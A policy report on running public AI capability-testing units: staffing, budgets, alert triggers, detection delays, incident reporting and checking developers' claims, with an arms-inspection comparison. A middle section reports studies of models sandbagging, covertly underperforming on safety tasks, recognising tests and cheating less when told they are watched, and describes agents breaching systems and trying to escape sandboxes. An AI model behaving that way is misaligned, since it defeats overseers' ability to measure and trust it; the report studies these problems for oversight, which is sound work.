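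It does this with constant staff turnover. Most professional staff, including inspectors, may serve no more than seven years, with limited exceptions. The rule brings in people with recent experience and opens posts to more nationalities. But if inspectors join at a steady rate and stay for the full term, a seventh of them leave every year and the average inspector has served for three and a half years. Someone who joined just before the last stockpile was destroyed would normally have to leave by the middle of 2030. After that, hardly any serving inspector would have seen a stockpile being destroyed.

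To limit the loss, the OPCW has brought former inspectors back on temporary contracts, and it uses written procedures and training to pass on what they know. In May 2023 it opened a Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague, with laboratories and space for practical exercises. It also relies on a network of national laboratories, which must keep passing tests on prepared samples to remain members. The network spreads expertise across many countries, and the tests regularly check that it is still there.

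OPCW teams soon needed the old skills again. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, they went back to look for the remains of a chemical weapons programme that the former government had never fully declared.

An AI unit could copy the OPCW's temporary contracts and regular checks. For example, it could pay former testers to work on a new model for two weeks a year, and test them by giving them a model with a known hidden ability to find. But AI testers' knowledge goes out of date faster. The chemistry of nerve agents changes slowly, so an inspector who left five years ago still knows most of what matters, while an AI tester who left then would never have used a model like today's. OPCW inspectors also have a treaty right of access, which most AI testers lack.

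Short terms therefore disrupt AI testing more than they appear to. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the American centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty". If a tour lasts two years and a newcomer needs six months to become fully useful, a quarter of each tour is spent learning. With a seven-year term, the share would be about 7%. Tours of duty can work if a few permanent staff maintain the contacts, hold the clearances and remember past tests.

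### An illustrative budget

The budget below is for a unit of 20 people that tests 12 models a year, eight closed and four open-weight. The prices are assumptions, apart from AISI's figure of $168 per run on Zero Energy. Staff costs include pensions, taxes and office space. The right-hand columns show one way to run the unit on half the money.

| Item | Full unit | Cost ($m) | Halved unit | Cost ($m) |
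|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 at $350,000 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Engineers who draw out model ability | 6 at $350,000 | 2.10 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Cyber specialists | 3 at $300,000 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | 3 at $250,000 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Secure-systems engineers | 2 at $250,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Test designers | 2 at $250,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Developer contacts, security, reporting | 3 at $200,000 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.40 |
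| Computing | 12 models | 1.52 | 6 models | 0.76 |
| Secure rooms and machines | One site | 1.00 | One site | 0.90 |
| New tests | 2 a year | 0.95 | 1 a year | 0.50 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | 0.92 | What remains | 0.04 |
| Total | 20 staff | 10.09 | 10 staff | 5.05 |

For each closed model, the unit makes 40 runs on each of five simulated networks, at a total cost of $33,600 at AISI's price. Trial runs to find the best prompts and tools cost another $67,200, and the biology and chemistry tests cost $20,000, bringing the total to $120,800 per model. The unit has to run open-weight models itself, and renting 64 chips for 30 days at $3 an hour each costs about $138,000 per model.

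One of the two new tests each year is a simulated network, which costs $500,000 (four people for five months at $25,000 per person per month). The other is a set of 300 secret questions, which costs $450,000 ($1,500 per question, including expert review). The budget does not cover laboratory studies of uplift, which need volunteers, supervision and much more time.

The total is close to the American centre's annual appropriation of $10 million, though the centre has other duties. Pay makes up more than half of the total and is the least certain figure. If the six engineers cost $700,000 each, the budget would rise by $2.1 million, which is more than the unit spends on computing.

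Halving the budget halves the number of models the unit can test, and it does further damage because the secure site costs almost as much as before, so the cuts fall on staff, new tests and the reserve. The full unit could use its reserve to test seven more closed models in a busy year. The smaller unit could not afford even one more, so it would have to ask for money just when it needed to act.

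It would also depend on individuals. If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing every cyber specialist in the same year is 0.8% with three specialists and 20% with one. The single post covering biology and chemistry would leave at least one of those subjects without a full expert.

With one new test a year, the unit would have to alternate between cyber and the other subjects, so each cyber test would have to last two years. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete would grow about sixfold in one year and about 34-fold in two. Few tests would still distinguish between strong models after two years.

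Savings elsewhere would not prevent this. Cutting all the computing, which is the easiest resource to buy back, would save only $1.5 million and stop the testing. Giving up biology and chemistry would save only about $1.4 million, because the engineers and the secure site serve every subject. A government that can afford only the smaller unit would do better to share the work with an ally, with one country maintaining the cyber tests and the other the biology and chemistry tests. Each country's agreements with developers would have to let it share its results with the other.

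## Watching for new capabilities on a smaller budget

A unit that can afford full tests on only six or twelve models a year can still watch the whole field if it works in three tiers. Its staff follow cheap signals all the time and run a short set of standard tests on every major release. They pay for expert or human studies only when a result passes a threshold they set in advance.

### Cheap signals and standard tests

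The cheap signals are developers' safety reports, public capability indexes such as Epoch AI's, and reports of incidents and misuse. One analyst can follow most of them. Public trackers also help, such as the startup Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports the tracker's figures on how often models exploit gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, so an analyst would want to check a high score from the Google model more carefully. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself. It has also developed tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, though it ranked one of them among the worst.

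Most of these signals concern a model's behaviour or safeguards, and the unit sees them when someone else chooses to publish them. The unit partly makes up for this by giving every major model the same standard tests, for example ten runs on each of two simulated networks and 300 secret biology and chemistry questions. At AISI's price of $168 a run, the 20 network runs cost $3,360, though staff time costs far more.

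### Sample triggers for cyber and biology

Many developers already use triggers in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal trigger as a rule that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that pairing tests with planned measures in this way would suit China's emergency system, which is being extended to AI.

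A public unit should still write its own triggers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

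The thresholds and deadlines below are samples that a unit would need to adjust.

| Field | Trigger | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A developer cannot rule out that a model has reached its highest cyber risk level | Run the standard tests, before release if possible | Two weeks |
| Cyber | A model takes over the hardest simulated network in at least 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model has done | Have specialists guide the model against defended networks | One month |
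| Cyber | An open-weight model matches a closed one already judged dangerous | Warn network defenders, then test the model without its safeguards | One week for the warning |
| Biology | On the secret questions, a model scores 10 points above the best model used in the last human study | Have experts compare plans that novices write with and without the model | Two months |
| Biology | Twice as many novices write workable plans with the model as without it | Commission a laboratory trial | Six months to start |
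| Both | A credible report links a model to a serious attack or an attempt to make a weapon | Tell the security agencies, then test the model on a harmless equivalent | Same day for the warning |

Under the "3 of 10" rule, a model that succeeds in 5% of runs would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a model that succeeds in half its runs would trigger an alarm about 95% of the time. But the rule would miss a model with a 30% success rate nearly 40% of the time. Lowering the threshold to a single success would catch that model 97% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm for 40% of the models with a 5% rate. For a capability as serious as taking over a network, a unit with money in reserve might accept the extra alarms.

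The best models already beat experts on AISI's written biology questions, so a trigger set at expert level would always be on. The threshold for biology should instead measure how far scores have risen since the last human study, so that the unit can tell when that study is out of date. The sample trigger is set at ten points because, on 300 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about eight points between two equally able models.

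### The novice laboratory trial

The most expensive studies put people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

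The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of seven or eight points.

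Other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, its members succeeded more often than the other group (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis planned after the results were known pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

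The models had clear weaknesses as teaching tools. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants also did not always use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test people with training. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

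The study is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage in laboratory work, but it cannot show the same for the models of late 2026. Under the sample trigger above, a new study would be due once a model scored ten points higher than those the participants used, which has very probably happened.

A small unit could not repeat such a trial often. Participants spent more than 22,000 paid hours in the laboratory, and the results were published six months after the last session. The unit could shorten the next trial by having an approved protocol and a laboratory agreement ready, and by first paying for the cheaper comparison of written plans.

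### How long a new capability goes unnoticed

The interval between tests largely determines the detection delay, which is the time between a capability's appearance and its detection. Suppose that testers run a test every T months, and that each test has an independent probability s of detecting the capability. If the capability appears at a random moment, the next test is on average T/2 months away. It takes 1/s tests on average to get the first detection, so there are 1/s − 1 misses before it, and each miss adds T months. The average delay is:

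T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

The table uses s = 0.6 and assumes the measured ability doubles every four months, a little faster than AISI's estimate for cyber. Both values are illustrative. The last two columns compare the delay with the time open-weight models lag behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, which is four to seven months.

| Interval between tests | Average delay | Growth in ability during the delay | Chance of a delay over 4 months | Chance of a delay over 7 months |
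|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 1.8-fold | 32% | 13% |
| 6 months | 7 months | 3.4-fold | 60% | 36% |
| 12 months | 14 months | 11-fold | 80% | 65% |

With quarterly tests, the unit would usually find a capability before anyone could download a model that had it, though in about a third of cases the delay in finding it would exceed the shorter lag. With yearly tests, the unit would find a capability, on average, seven to ten months after open-weight models had caught up.

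Better tests cannot make up for long gaps between them. Even a perfect yearly test would take six months on average to detect a new capability. A quarterly test with s at 0.6 would take 3.5 months, and raising s to 0.9 would cut that to 1.8 months.

Timing tests to releases also shortens the delay, because new capabilities tend to arrive with new models. If a developer releases a model every four months and the unit tests each one on release day, there is no initial wait and the average delay is 4(1/0.6 − 1), or 2.7 months. With tests every four months on fixed dates, the average delay would be 4.7 months. The unit still needs an occasional test between releases, since users can find better tools and prompts for an existing model.

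### Why tests keep missing the same capability

These delays are underestimates if a test that misses a capability once tends to miss it again. Suppose half of all dangerous capabilities are easy to catch (s = 0.9) and half are hard (s = 0.3). The average sensitivity is still 0.6, but the average delay with quarterly tests rises from 3.5 months to 5.2. The same problem made several clean tests less reassuring.

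Sandbagging is one possible cause. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so it judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it still judged only two correctly.

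Training on a single correct worked example of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Some honest models also improved, so testers could not use the improvement to identify which models had been sandbagging. This matters less for capability testing, where testers only need to know what a model can do. Testers can train open-weight models on their own machines, but they need the developer's agreement to train closed ones. The method may also work less well on models that sandbag without having been trained to, because Taylor and colleagues had trained theirs to underperform on cue.

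A model can also underperform without any plan to deceive. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes research in which OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the safety tasks suspect but did not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, a tester who always described tasks the same way would get the same low score each time.

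Models are also good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The newest model from each closed developer did best. Among open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the smallest were close to guessing and that training after the initial stage mattered more than size. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested when no one asks, or act differently if it does.

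The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. Newer models may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

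A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its results. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed the purpose of the test, against 22.8% when it guessed the opposite purpose. The tests were matched only approximately to real cases. Like the Fable experiment, the study measured conduct, and there is less direct evidence that awareness lowers scores on dangerous skills.

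Weak prompting is probably a more common cause of repeated misses. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A unit that has lost its best engineers may keep using last year's prompts and so miss the same abilities in every new model.

### What a change of method gains

Suppose a test detects 60% of dangerous capabilities on its first run and misses the other 40% however often the unit repeats it. If a second method also misses 40%, independently of the first, only 16% of capabilities go undetected by both. Alternating the two methods each quarter takes no more runs than repeating one of them. The gain is smaller if the methods tend to miss the same capabilities, as they usually will.

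The methods therefore need to differ substantially. The unit could change the target network, let a specialist guide the model, train the model on one worked example, or describe the task in another way. Rewording the same questions is a much smaller change. The unit should keep a fixed core of tests so that it can compare models over time, and vary the rest.

OpenAI takes a similar view of testing whether models behave as intended. It combines fixed tests, observation in real use and AI agents that search for failures, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and trying to leave an isolated environment. Such searches can find problems that fixed tests miss, but they do not measure how often those problems occur in normal use. A public unit would need the developer's help to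 observe a closed model in use.

Testers should also record how easily a model can recognise each test as a test. EvalDetectBench works with any test built for AISI's Inspect, so a small unit can add this check cheaply. If the model recognised the test, a low score is weak evidence of safety, but a high score is still evidence of ability, provided that the model did not cheat or remember the answers, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

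The checks will probably have to become more demanding. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Incident reports and what the law adds

Incidents can reveal abilities that no test covered. On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an organisation following the guidance first notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised and shares timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It then makes any reports the law requires, including to CISA and the police.

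After that, the agencies ask it to voluntarily send details of the incident to CAISSI and the NSA and explain what the agent did without permission. They also want reports of near-misses, which are events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

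The guidance covers only part of what a dual-use monitor needs. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital, the model is following instructions, so the attack falls outside the definition. So does an attack in which someone hijacks an agent with hidden commands. A control incident can still show capability, such as when an agent breaks into a real network unaided. But the unit also needs a separate channel for reports of deliberate misuse. The unit could ask developers to report accounts they close for attempted cyberattacks or weapons work, and give security researchers a confidential way to report what they find.

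Reports can also arrive late. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. By his own tally, the true number is probably over 80. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one. The co-founder sells security services and chose striking cases, but these delays are close to the 3.5-month average delay for quarterly tests, so a reporting channel that is always open may be no faster than testing.

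Voluntary reporting also leaves gaps. If organisations report each incident independently with probability r, the first report arrives on average with incident number 1/r. At r = 0.2 that is the fifth incident, and at r = 0.8 it is usually the first or second. A change in r can also be mistaken for a change in the danger. If the share of incidents reported rises from 20% to 60%, the number of reports triples even if the number of incidents stays the same.

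Legal duties can raise that share and set deadlines. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2022 law will generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* notes that the rule implementing the law was still under White House review on 11 November 2026. Federal civilian agencies must already report to CISA, but until the rule takes effect, CISA can only encourage most others to do so.

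Even then, the American duty would fall on the victims of attacks, who may not know an AI system was involved. CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November, uses standard terms for attackers' techniques so that analysts can link related cases. That could help them notice a method spreading unusually fast, but they would need the developer's records to connect it to a particular model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work, so American practice is not yet settled.

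Without waiting for the rules, a small unit can agree with CISA and developers to receive a copy of any report that involves AI. It can keep a short record of each case: the model and version, the tools it had, whether a person instructed it, and what it achieved. It should also record when the incident happened and when someone first noticed it. After a year, the unit could use those dates to measure the detection delay and compare it with the calculated one.

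## Checking what developers report

A small testing unit gets much of its information from developers, including which models exist, what the developers' own tests found and which incidents occurred. Developers have a commercial interest in giving reassuring answers. Even an honest developer can mislead the unit, for example if its testers prompt a model badly or examine a version that later training changes.

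A verifier has to check whether the reported results are correct and, separately, whether the developer has reported every relevant model, including those used only by the company's staff, copies saved partway through training and versions without safeguards. Rerunning a test can expose a wrong score but not a model missing from the report.

Let c be the probability that a developer reports a given dangerous model, and s the sensitivity of the tests on the models it reports. The chance of detecting the dangerous model is then:

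c × s

If c is 0.8 and s is 0.6, the chance is 48%. Raising s to 0.9 increases it to 72%, but even perfect tests could not bring it above 80%. A company with something to hide would probably leave out the models most worth testing, so c could be low even if the company reported nearly all its models.

Models can do harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

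### From published documents to evaluators on site

The table starts with the weakest form of access. The last column assumes that no law compels the developer to cooperate.

| Form of access | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer claims and has promised | Whether the claims are true | The developer, by publishing less |
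| Remote queries | How one version responds to the tester's own questions | What the model could do without safeguards | The developer, by closing the account |
| A model without safeguards | Much more of what that model can do | Whether a stronger model exists | The developer; nobody, once the weights are public |
| Internal records | Which models staff trained, tested and used, and what went wrong | Anything staff did not record or hand over | The developer |
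| Evaluators on site | Whether the records match what staff do | Projects and sites the evaluators cannot see | The developer, when the contract allows |

Published documents are most useful when they contain promises that outsiders can check. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without clear justification. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so outsiders could not assume that anyone inside was checking either.

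Remote queries let testers apply their own methods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered offensive cyber skills and the planning of laboratory work. Testers still rely on the company to supply the version it names. They can partly check this by sending the same questions to the public model after release. A large difference in the answers would need an explanation, though the developer may have changed the model for good reasons.

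Testers benefit from access to a model without safeguards because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. This access matters most for dual-use skills, where developers train their models to refuse. But even a perfect test of one such model cannot show what other models the company has.

Internal records can help verify what developers report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model. However, METR had to trust the companies to identify their most capable models, and the companies approved which private information METR could disclose.

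Evaluators on site can follow up what they find, for example by asking engineers about a training run that appears in a computing log but not in the list of models. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, and that testing a model alone cannot show, for instance, whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo has since been hired for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

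### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give outside evaluators access, but on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

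The METR team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the access but says six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A team this size can still investigate a few important questions well, provided it chooses them itself.

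OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI gives each organisation the access its assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

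The publication terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that evidence was missing but could not judge how serious it was.

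The choice of what to assess is a larger limitation for dual-use monitoring. OpenAI's first assessments cover its safeguards and whether models act as their developers intend. METR, for example, will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. These assessments would not replace a government team that tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and a close study of one training run would not show that OpenAI had reported all the others.

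### What developers would still have to do

If a dedicated programme ended, most American developers would still have obligations, but few of those obligations would involve an outside check of dual-use capabilities. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Date of effect | Legal force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December | Voluntary | An auditor the company chooses |
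| Embedded evaluators | October 2026 at Anthropic; November at OpenAI | Public pledges and private contracts | Evaluators the company admits |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | State law; fines of up to $1 million per violation | No audit duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | State law; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No audit duty |
| Illinois audit duty | 2028 | State law | An audit |
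| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | EU law; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, and an internal team to check those controls. Each also promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

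CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't help to identify a company that hires an undemanding auditor.

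The auditor's task under the Accord is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could confirm that every filter works as designed without testing what the model can do or asking whether the company has a stronger model. The Accord also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so results from different companies may not be comparable.

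The promises may have some legal weight because they are public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks them. A violation would be easiest to prove if the company hired no auditor at all. Proving that an audit was too weak would be much harder, because the Accord does not define a good one.

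California's SB 53 is more specific about reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which gives officials some information about unreleased systems. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but gives officials no routine way to check whether a statement is true. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

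New York's law similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Illinois will also require audits, but only from 2028, so this would not help if a programme closed in 2027. California also has a law on AI auditors. Such rules can improve audits, but an audit still happens only if someone requires or wants it.

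The EU has the power closest to an inspector's. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code. But this power applies to models on the European market and may not cover one that a company uses only internally in another country.

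If Britain's testing programme closed, British officials could still read what developers publish under American and European law and ask developers to keep cooperating voluntarily, but they could not use the European Commission's powers. A country that wants to verify results itself needs its own right of access or an agreement with a government that has one.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

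An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. There is no public evidence that the relationship has affected Accenture's findings, but an outsider would find it hard to tell if it had.

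Careful auditors have a commercial reason to want rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that a credible market protects them from being undercut by careless competitors. Without a minimum standard, a developer can buy a cheaper, quicker audit and still tell the public it has been audited.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body between AI developers and their auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, pay them from fees charged to developers that choose to take part, and assign an auditor to each developer so that a favourable report would not win the auditor more work. This would go further than American financial auditing, where an independent board oversees auditors but companies still choose and pay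 them.

A field experiment on pollution audits supports the idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Measuring chimney emissions a second time is also easier than establishing the most a model can do.

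The Cato Institute argues that letting developers choose auditors without government licensing avoids delays and rigidity. The concern is reasonable because methods in this field change every few months. A clearinghouse could reduce the problem by accrediting auditors on how well they find hidden abilities that the clearinghouse already knows about, without prescribing their tests.

The clearinghouse's funding is a more serious weakness. If the fee is optional, a developer can leave and withdraw its funding after an unwelcome report, which would make the clearinghouse as vulnerable as the programme it was meant to replace. A compulsory fee would solve this but needs legislation, whereas a deposit covering several years could start by agreement. The small number of capable evaluators is also a constraint. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an assignment system has little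 effect if only two or three organisations can do the job.

Political independence would also be hard to maintain. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it presents private auditors under government oversight as a response. But a president could still put pressure on the body that accredits and assigns those auditors, as the removal of the American testing centre's director suggests. Congress could require the clearinghouse to publish each assignment and the date of each completed audit, which would at least make interference easier to see.

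### Iraq with and without inspectors

Iraq is the best-known case in which inspectors left, outsiders relied on remote information, and inspectors later returned to check that information. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission carried out most of the inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out the nuclear ones.

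The inspectors in Iraq had to establish whether its weapons declarations were accurate and whether they were complete. They could check declared weapons by counting and destroying them, but checking declared sites could not expose the biological weapons programme, which Iraq at first denied having. Inspectors learned from import records that Iraq had brought in far more growth medium, the material used to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August.

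Weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and inspections did not resume until November 2002. Until then, foreign governments relied on satellite images, intercepted communications and defectors. In October 2002 an American intelligence assessment stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. One of its main sources on biological weapons was a defector who had invented his account of mobile laboratories.

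Analysts saw more trucks in satellite images of suspected chemical sites and took this as a sign that Iraq was moving weapons. A presidential commission later found that some of the apparent increase came from taking pictures more often. Even a clear picture of a truck could not show what was inside it. Similarly, a satellite image of a data centre may show that the building uses a lot of power, but not what its chips are computing.

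When the inspectors returned, they carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in less than four months, not counting the IAEA's visits. They found some undeclared empty warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no active stockpiles. The IAEA established that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forged, and reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

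The inspectors could not clear up everything, because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records and could not prove that they were gone. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles and had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Soldiers later found thousands of chemical shells, but these dated from before the Gulf War.

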